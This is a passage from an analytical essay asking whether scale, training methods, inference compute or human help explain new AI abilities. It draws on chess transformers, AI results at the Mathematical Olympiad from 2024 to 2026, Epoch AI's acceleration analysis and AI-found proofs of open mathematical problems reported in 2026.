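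On present evidence, ordinary reinforcement learning mostly helps models more reliably solve familiar kinds of problems that they could already solve some of the time. It can also help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, when it has partial successes to build on. All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used 8 billion or fewer. Leading laboratories train much larger models for longer, so their results could differ.

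### A budget instead of "impossible"

Given unlimited attempts, even random guessing will eventually produce any proof. A program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 will produce a particular 20-token proof about once in 10^100 attempts. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one half will produce it about once in a million. Both chances are above zero, but only the second is large enough to be useful. Brown et al. and Yue et al. both acknowledge this, and reply that the successes they count occur within a practical number of attempts.

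A workable standard is that a system can do a task if it succeeds with a stated probability, within a stated budget of attempts and compute, as judged by a stated checker. For an even chance of success in k attempts, the chance of success on each attempt, p, must be about 0.7/k, or 0.07% for a thousand attempts. The budget should include compute because some attempts use more of it than others. An 8-billion-parameter model can make about nine attempts with the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one of the same length. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama 3 models of these two sizes equal compute, the smaller one solved more of the Lean problems, while the larger one nearly always did better at competitive programming.

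Their programming results show how the standard works. The budget was 10,000 attempts at each of 140 problems, with at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, and the checker was a set of test cases. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so Gemma-2B used at most about 4 × 10^16 operations per problem. It solved about ten of the problems. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, could use six times as much compute and solved none. With one attempt per problem, both models would almost certainly have scored zero and looked equally incapable. The larger budget revealed a limited ability in Gemma-2B but none in Pythia. Pythia's success rate on any one problem could still have been as high as 0.03%, so a million attempts might have revealed some ability there too.

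## Is model size the cause, or something else that changed?

Suppose a new system can prove theorems that its predecessor never proved, even with a generous budget of attempts. The ability is new in practice, but its cause is still unclear. The new system may have more parameters, but it will usually differ in several other ways too, and each needs its own comparison:

| What changed | Comparison that would isolate it |
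|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Several sizes of one architecture, with the same data and training method |
| Training data | One size, with different amounts or kinds of data |
| Training method | One pretrained model, with and without the further training |
| Inference compute | One finished model, with different budgets for reasoning, attempts or search |
| Tools and checkers | One finished model on the same budget, with and without the tool |
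| Help from people | One system, with and without translated problems, hints or chosen examples |

Even the first comparison doesn't fully isolate model size, because a larger model takes more compute to train on the same data. Researchers can hold either data or compute constant, but not both.

If each of the six factors can be old or new, there are 64 possible systems. A laboratory that announces a result usually shows only two of them, the old system and the new one.

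### Chess with and without search

One chess study comes close to a controlled experiment. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a transformer could play without looking ahead. They took 10 million games from Lichess.org and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion estimates would take one copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

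The team then trained transformers of three sizes to predict these estimates. A program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. Unlike an ordinary engine, it doesn't examine the replies that might follow.

| Parameters | Rating in a tournament between programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 2025 | 88.9% |
| 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
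| 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |

In fast games on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Two possible reasons are that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

Size clearly helped. Given the 274-point gap in the tournament ratings, the largest network should take about 83% of the points against the smallest. But more parameters helped only when there were enough data. In a separate experiment with 10,000 games, networks with 7 million parameters or more began to *overfit*, meaning they kept improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. With 100,000 games or more, the overfitting stopped, and accuracy generally rose with both size and data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that strong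 play emerges only when both are large enough. Strong play didn't emerge abruptly, though, since even the smallest network in the table solved most of the puzzles.

Some changes greatly improved results without adding parameters. A small network solved 40.5% of chess puzzles with 4 layers and 81.3% with 16 layers and the same number of parameters. A network trained to predict the value of every legal move solved 83.3%, while one trained to predict only Stockfish's preferred move solved 65.7%. Most of that difference probably came from the amount of data, because each position supplies about 29 move values but only one preferred move.

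Search made a larger difference than size. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, has a network of 27.6 million parameters. Its rating was 1992 when it chose the move with the best estimated value, and 2470 when it used the same network to search ahead. That gain of 478 points is larger than the gain from making the transformer thirty times bigger. AlphaZero with search also rated higher than the 270-million-parameter transformer, with about a tenth of the parameters, although the two were trained very differently.

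The transformer also depended on search. Most of it took place before training, when Stockfish produced the estimates, but a little happened during play. If the network and Stockfish both rated the network's five best moves above a 99% chance of winning, Stockfish chose the move, because otherwise the program sometimes moved aimlessly in a won position and failed to win. This exception can't explain how the network reached those positions, but it does make "without search" an incomplete description of the program.

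### An older model that played better

For a while, older language models beat newer ones at chess, which shouldn't have happened if size or general ability decided how well they play. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in 2023, continues a piece of text instead of answering in a chat. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests it reached a rating of 1755 against programs, although OpenAI hadn't built it for chess. Nicholas Carlini, a casual player, connected it to Lichess and reported in *Playing chess with large language models* (2023) that it could beat him. Ruoss and colleagues left out GPT-4, a generally more capable model, because Carlini had found that it struggled to finish a game without making illegal moves.

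Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes experiments by the blogger Dynomight, who found that most language models were terrible at chess, with one older model as the exception. Dynomight mainly attributes this to the format of the prompt. Continuing the written record of a game is a natural task for a language model, and the moves get much worse when the game is presented as a conversation. After extensive work on the prompt, Dynomight got the newer GPT-4o to play nearly as well as the old model, so GPT-4o already had much of the ability but didn't show it when prompted in the usual way.

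Outside help can have just as large an effect. *ChessBench* (2026) reports that giving Anthropic's Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. This is weak evidence because a chatbot wrote the report, but the comparison is the right kind because the model stayed the same.

### Three years of the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours and must write full proofs. The leading AI scores rose by seven points a year from 2024 to 2026, but the systems behind them had little in common:

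| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 42 |
| Systems | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) and an experimental model (OpenAI) | dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) and a contest agent (Huawei) |
| Formal search | Central | None | Huawei's agent put problems into formal terms |
| Reinforcement learning | Millions of problems in Lean | General language models trained for long reasoning | Part of RedNote's training |
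| Inference compute | Up to three days per problem | Gemini explored several solutions in parallel within the time limit | RedNote's system repeatedly wrote, checked and improved proofs |

The 2024 system, AlphaProof, is the best documented. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a language model that proposes steps in Lean, combined with a search that tries them out. The model has 3 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many as GPT-3, which could hardly add five-digit numbers. Unusual size therefore doesn't explain why AlphaProof is good at proofs.

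Much of AlphaProof's improvement came from reinforcement learning. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove them. Even mistranslated statements were useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. This took about 80,000 TPU-days, the equivalent of running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. Success on unseen problems rose steadily throughout. By the end, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past IMO problems with a short search, which earlier versions couldn't do even with vastly more search.

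For the hardest problems, the system generated variations of the problem and trained on them until it could solve the original. This is inference compute in the sense that it happens after someone asks the question, but it also changes the parameters. Hubert and colleagues measured how much the extra effort helped:

| Average compute per problem | Past IMO problems, without geometry | University contest problems (Putnam) |
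|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variations | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variations | 58.3% | 56.1% |

All four rows start from the same trained network, so the number of parameters can't explain the improvement. But the last row takes 360,000 times as much compute as the first.

People and other programs helped too. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that experts first translated the problems into formal language by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, using a language model and a geometry engine a hundred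 times faster than its predecessor. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

The 2025 system used neither translators nor Lean. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Gemini read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. They credit new reinforcement learning techniques and "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them. Gemini also had a collection of high-quality solutions and some general hints on IMO problems. The organisers confirmed that the proofs were correct but didn't examine the system that produced them.

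Willison's post on the Google result notes that OpenAI's model got the same score on the same five problems. In Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI's Alexander Wei says that the model worked without tools or internet access and that the result didn't come from a narrow method for this one task. The Decoder reports that three former IMO medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI, and that the company described the model as a general reasoning model that drew on recent advances in reinforcement learning. If this is accurate, general training had replaced many of the specialised methods used in 2024. But outsiders can't tell how much of the result came from a better base model, better reinforcement learning or more inference compute, because all three could have changed.

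The perfect scores of 2026 are even harder to attribute to size. They came from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, notes that RedNote's dots-note-3.0 was the lightest of three models in its family. But DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) reports that RedNote's developers also built a harness around a version of the model, an internal program that generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The developers had promised a full technical report but hadn't published it by mid-August.

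Huawei entered a system built for the contest rather than a general model. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) describes three parts: one that turns the problem into a formal representation, one that reasons at length and rechecks intermediate results, and one that calls tools for algebra and geometric drawing. So the system brought back some of the methods of 2024 and combined them with long reasoning.

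Several other systems could apparently do as well. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that an investor, Deedy Das, gave the 2026 problems to four leading models and said all four scored a perfect 42, though this was outside the official marking. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did.

Smaller models varied widely. Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant, gave the same problems to Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters that uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. The model scored 16, the same as the median contestant. But Machine Heart, an AI news outlet, reported that a model of about the same size reached gold-medal level in mathematics and physics olympiads. The Shanghai AI Lab had trained that model in two stages of reinforcement learning and let it write,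 verify and revise its proofs over more than 100,000 tokens. The two models may not have faced the same year's problems, but size can hardly explain the difference.

### Did progress speed up when reasoning models arrived?

The Olympiad is one contest a year, so it can't show whether a change of method altered the general rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for such a change in four measures:

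- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale
- the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which the model has to write working code

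Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. For the mathematics index, it estimated a hidden ability θ for each model based on which questions the model answered correctly. The chance of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. This puts models on a common scale even when they took tests of different difficulty.

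Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which represents constant progress. Another used two lines, one for *reasoning models*, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and one for all other models. A third was a line that could bend at one point. The remaining five sped up continuously: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

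A more flexible curve can always fit past data better, so the team judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error over the following six months, then added another data point and repeated.

On the first three measures, progress from 2023 onwards clearly sped up rather than following a single line. The two-line curve predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. But some of the continuously accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data don't establish the exact growth rate or a clean break.

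Epoch AI's later figures show ECI scores rising by 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the best other models. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, scored 136.6 in September 2024. The best earlier model had scored 130.0, so the gap was about a year's progress at the slower rate.

A single straight line best predicted progress on WeirdML, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change might have gone undetected. The three measures that did speed up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, areas where developers can check answers automatically and have deliberately tried to improve.

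Epoch AI also warns that the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other: more inference compute, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration of the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and a similar acceleration on METR's measure to October. The method may not be able to date a change that precisely, or something else may have already begun to speed up progress.

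In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3 model, each with 235 billion parameters. The ordinary version scores 139.0 on the ECI and the reasoning version 144.8. Size can't explain the gap, since it is the same for both. But the reasoning version had different training and also writes more before it answers, and the comparison doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

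### Small models that match large ones

Within one family, size still matters. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models score higher on the ECI at every step up in size, from 87.3 with half a billion parameters to 119.2 with 32 billion. Across families and years, Epoch AI's table contains many small models that match or beat much larger ones:

| Smaller model | ECI | Larger model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (September 2023) | 111.8 | Falcon-180B (September 2023) | 111.7 |
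| Llama 3-8B (April 2024) | 116.3 | LLaMA-65B (February 2023) | 109.7 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters (December 2024) | 131.0 | Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | 129.0 |

The margins of error overlap in all three pairs, so the small models may not be better, but they are at least close. In a more recent pair, the margins of error can't explain the gap. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, the model that only matched the median Olympiad contestant, scores 145.0. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model when it came out in February 2025, scores 137.6.

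A small model can take more compute to train than a large one. Meta trained LLaMA-65B on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3-8B on about 15 trillion. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that is about 5.5 × 10^23 operations for the larger model and 7.2 × 10^23 for the smaller one. Llama 3-8B is therefore not evidence that scale no longer matters, because scale includes training compute as well as model size.

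### Better methods or more compute?

The usual way to separate the effect of scale from that of a better method is to measure how much compute each method needs to reach a given result, since a better method needs less. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with equal compute, so its advantage came from a better method. Making a geometry engine a hundred times faster lets it do a hundred times as much search in the same time, the same gain as running that part of the system on a hundred times as much hardware.

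This accounting works well when a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but not when the method helps mainly at large scale. Suppose an old method scores 20% with little compute and 25% with a lot, while a new one scores 25% and 60%. Together, the new method and the extra compute add 40 points. Either one alone adds 5, and the other 30 appear only when both are present, so there is no meaningful way to divide those 30 between them. AlphaProof's training seems to have worked like this, since extra search helped much more after reinforcement learning had improved how the search was guided.

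The strongest case for scale starts from the fact that most methods that look like alternatives to it are also ways of using compute. Stockfish ran for the equivalent of 24 years to label chess moves, and AlphaProof's reinforcement learning took 80,000 TPU-days. Parallel reasoning runs one model many times over. Hubert and colleagues note that two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, improved by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute, both in reinforcement learning and in inference. Cheap compute also lets researchers run the many experiments by which they find better methods. On this view, adding parameters was just the most convenient way to use compute until about 2024, and developers have since found others.

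I find this persuasive as an explanation of what the methods need, but much less persuasive as an explanation of what caused any one result.

AlphaProof's score on past IMO problems rose by between four and five percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute per problem. At that rate, going from 58% to 100% would take about nine more tenfold increases, or a billion times the 500 TPU-days it already used. With those 500 TPU-days, it solved only 20% of the combinatorics problems, against more than 70% in algebra and number theory. A year later, Gemini solved five of six new problems within the contest's time limit. Google hasn't said how many chips that took, but it can't have used a billion times more compute, so a large part of the improvement must have come from using compute differently.

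## What do the mathematical results of 2026 show?

Olympiad problems have known solutions, but in 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that nobody had solved, one at a time at first and in the hundreds by October. These proofs are the most impressive demonstrations so far, so they are a good test of the four claims.

### From unit distances to exotic spheres

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős proposed that the number is never more than n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI's announcement, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, describes arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Because δ does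 not shrink as n grows, the number of pairs eventually exceeds Erdős's limit.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, gives a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex then shrinks and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000.

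On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. One concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. The position of the zeros determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver of the strip. The new proof excludes them from an eighth of the strip on each side. Another manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), this implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives.

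Later that month, two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with n, and many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on this. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of the company's refutation on 16 October with no human input.

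On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and no ordinary paper explains it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a group of independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers the next day to confirm that every step is valid.

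The last result came on 4 December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing an "exotic" sphere. Such a sphere has the same topology as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof that one such sphere exists, and that the six papers also argue that there are infinitely many.

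### Ten thousand agents or three hours

OpenAI used very different amounts of computation for the Navier–Stokes proof and for most of the October results:

| | Navier–Stokes | Average October result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 10,000 at once | Usually one |
| Time | 88 hours | The equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Text generated | 130 billion tokens | Very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens |
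| Instructions | Several rounds, with results passed between groups | Usually a single prompt |

Leech and colleagues estimated the token range for October and put the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. By their estimate, the Navier–Stokes effort generated 6,500 to 130,000 times as much text as the average October result required. But its 130 billion tokens were spread over 10,000 agents, an average of 13 million each, about what a single agent may have used in October. So the September system mostly did more thinking in parallel, with agents exchanging 2.7 million messages, and each agent may not have thought for much longer.

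OpenAI's staff also steered the Navier–Stokes effort. They gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, some to prove and others to disprove. Nearly 100 agents first worked for about 50 hours to solve a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. Partway through, they switched the agents to a version of the model with more training. OpenAI confirms that the group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

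Outside information also helped OpenAI choose the problem. The company started after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumours turned out to concern Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to this kind of force after learning of their work, Scientific American reports. OpenAI denies having seen any of the work before its release. According to Scientific American, OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, though its Navier–Stokes proof did follow a similar method to the pair's.

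Even if OpenAI saw nothing, a rumour that a problem has been solved makes it much easier to decide where to use 130 billion tokens. Specialists had also begun to suspect the right answer, that Navier–Stokes can break down. Quanta Magazine traces this change of opinion to work by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo in 2013, before which few people expected a breakdown.

The October results are better evidence about the model itself, because steering and the amount of search can explain much less when a single agent works from one prompt with a few hours of computing. The proof about zeros of the zeta function is an exception. OpenAI says that it did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours.

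The Riemann proof fits neither method. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, first in an easier setting and then in one that seemed to allow combining two ideas, and says that Claude made a key suggestion near the end. The proof shows what a specialist and a model can do together, but it is hard to tell from it what the model can do alone.

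### Counting the failures

OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions in special cases. About 234 problems, or 5.9% of those tried, were therefore counted as fully solved. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof.

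A low success rate would matter less if the model had failed mainly on the hardest problems, and more if it had succeeded only on obscure ones that nobody had seriously tried. The available numbers count against the second possibility. The results include 90 of 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important open problems in mathematics. That is 18% of the ranked problems even if OpenAI tried all 500, and a higher share if it tried fewer. So the famous problems fell about twice as often as the rest, or more. (The ranking may favour problems with a large literature, which gives a model more to work with.)

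The number of problems tried also affects how sudden the progress looks. In August OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't say how many problems it had tried without success. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a rumour from a mathematician's blog that it tried around 500, for a success rate of about 2%.

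If the rumour is right, the number of results rose 37-fold in two months, but OpenAI also tried eight times as many problems, so the success rate rose between four- and fivefold. That is still a large improvement in a short time, but it would have looked much less dramatic if OpenAI had tried 4,000 problems in August and released about 80 results.

Spending per result doesn't seem to explain the difference. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the August solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in tokens. This is apparently the total for all ten, though Willison understood it as the cost of each. Both readings, about $200 or $2,000 per problem, are in the same broad range as the October estimate.

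Success rates are hard to compare when the problems differ. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but this difference doesn't show that the model had become five times worse. Both the August and the October rates depend on who chose the problems, how hard they were, and how much progress counted as a result.

OpenAI set out to test its model on all the open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one, Navier–Stokes. More than half of the 300 billion tokens went to the others. But staff moved agents away from those problems early, so the failures are weak evidence that the model couldn't have solved them.

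### What earlier models had managed

A year before the October release, AI had no comparable results. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found existing answers online (Olson, 2025, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*).

Another set of tests suggests that GPT-5 had some ability at research mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes tests of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard problems with known answers. The model solved six in one run and eight when Epoch AI combined two runs, including one that no other model had solved.

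The next comparison came in February 2026 with First Proof, a test of ten research-level problems set by leading mathematicians. Publicly available systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, confidently wrote proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable. OpenAI said that at least five of the ten proofs from its own internal model were probably right, though experts had found a mistake in one that it had been confident about, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. That model had more help, because OpenAI staff sometimes suggested retrying promising strategies and, for some problems, chose the best of a few attempts, according to the company's *first proof submissions*.

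By May, the unit-distance proof had impressed mathematicians far more than any earlier AI result. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no previous AI proof had come close to its standard, and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the only interesting result AI had so far produced on its own. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes both, and adds that people had to rewrite the proof to make it clear. In August, the ten Astra results included one on a problem that Henry Yuen, a quantum computing researcher, had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. He writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) that these problems affected him personally in a way that the earlier announcements had not.

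Whether the first claim is right, that the ability was absent before, depends on which ability is meant. Models could already write correct research-level proofs in February, though unreliably. None had been observed to settle a famous open problem before May. It is harder to establish whether that second ability was truly absent, because nobody has published results from an older model on the October problems with the same budget, or from 10,000 copies of one on Navier–Stokes.

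### Was it abrupt?

Progress was extremely fast in calendar time. Less than five months passed between Litt's remark about the only interesting result and the release of 372. But open problems are an even stricter measure than exact match. Proving an old theorem earns no credit, however difficult the proof, because someone has already proved it. A model gets its first point only once it can do something no mathematician has done, and there are thousands of problems at that level because people have been collecting them for decades.

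A simple example shows how this can turn steady improvement into a burst of solved problems. Suppose that mathematicians have solved everything up to difficulty 100, and that 4,000 open problems are spread evenly between 100 and 150. A model that improves by one point a month will solve no open problems at 98, 99 or 100. At 101 it will solve 80, and at 105 it will solve 400, roughly the October total. Real difficulty can't be placed on one scale like this, and some problems that are hard for people are easy for models, but the general effect should remain.

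Some partial progress was visible before the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The October proof about the zeta function implies that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis, proved about six weeks later, reduces this to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^24, the possible error falls from about 10^21 to about 10^12. In the view of the mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, nobody had imagined proving the October result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. However, the two proofs came from different companies, and one came from a person working with a model, so they can't be read as successive results from one system.

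OpenAI began training the new model on 28 August and decided to try the Millennium problems on 1 September, citing a "step change" in the model's performance. From the rest of its account, this seems to mean that the model scored much higher than its predecessors on the company's benchmarks, including mathematics. OpenAI gave no scores, didn't name the benchmarks, and didn't say whether the scores had jumped during training or only from one model to the next. A smooth improvement would also look like a step if it were measured only at its start and end.

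### Was it scale?

OpenAI describes the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" but doesn't give its number of parameters, the amount or kind of data, or the training compute. Readers therefore can't use anything OpenAI has published about the results to check the claim that scale caused them.

OpenAI probably started from a model that was already pretrained, because the effort began four days after training did, and pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months. The improvement OpenAI noticed by 1 September therefore probably came from further training. The dates don't show whether the pretrained model was larger than the one behind Astra. Further training can also take a great deal of compute, so scale in that sense may still be the cause.

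Long reasoning contributed to the results from the beginning. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (Marcus), the computer scientist Cal Newport describes the unit-distance model as tuned for long chains of thought, which give it something like a working memory.

Two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within weeks of each other, so whatever made this possible was probably not a trick that only one of them had found. Both companies have been increasing model size, reinforcement learning and inference compute at the same time, so the cause could be any or all of these.

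The proofs offer some hints about what improved. Many use known methods in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The paper on the zeta function describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Kim Morrison explains that one of the two Poincaré proofs follows a research programme that Morrison had helped to develop as a mathematician. That proof, unlike the other, had no Lean version at the time. A model that knows most of the literature and rarely makes a mistake could prove a lot by combining methods like these. Greater reliability over long arguments could therefore explain the results at least as well as a wholly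 new kind of reasoning.

Other proofs are stranger and look less like recombination, though it's hard to be sure until more people understand them. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career. She found that the proof relies on a new recursive code, a way of representing information with redundancy, that resembles neither of the two familiar ones. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck on how to define the whole numbers within the fractions by a certain type of formula, and the model's proof avoids that step.

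### How mathematicians and critics read the results

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, responded the day after the October release. His *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) objects that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about the procedure, architecture, training or failure rate. He thought the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever".

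Marcus's complaint about the failure rate was mistaken or premature. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company had published statistics on the number of problems attempted, along with compute estimates and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. The other complaints are well supported. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs, and they object to OpenAI calling the short summaries "reasoning traces".

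Marcus's suspicion about Lean is partly testable. If the system had depended on Lean to guide its search, every successful search should have produced a Lean proof, but fewer than half the October results had one at first. For Navier–Stokes, the agents finished the mathematical argument first, and GPT‑6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. So Lean apparently didn't guide the agents to that proof. Lean may well have supplied rewards during training, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it did.

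Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, accepts the results as reported and calls 6 October one of the biggest days in mathematical history. But he points out that almost no human had understood any of the proofs, and Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. He concludes that the results affect everyone in mathematics, theoretical computer science and mathematical physics who cares about solving crisply stated problems. This covers a lot of mathematics, but not choosing which problems to work on or developing theories that don't yet have a precise question to answer.

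Terence Tao had accepted the central point before the October release. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), he published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself, that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. The signatories also criticise the aims and conduct of the AI companies, so mathematicians' anger at OpenAI need not mean that they doubt the results.

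Leech and colleagues come closest to weighing both sides. They call the success rate "insanely impressive" and note that only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, single objects that break a general rule, so the model was mostly proving general statements. They also state clearly what OpenAI did not disclose.

Marcus and the mathematicians disagree less than their tone suggests. The model solved problems in most branches of mathematics, which shows that it is general within the field. Marcus is right that nothing in the release shows how it performs outside mathematics.

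### Tests that would settle it

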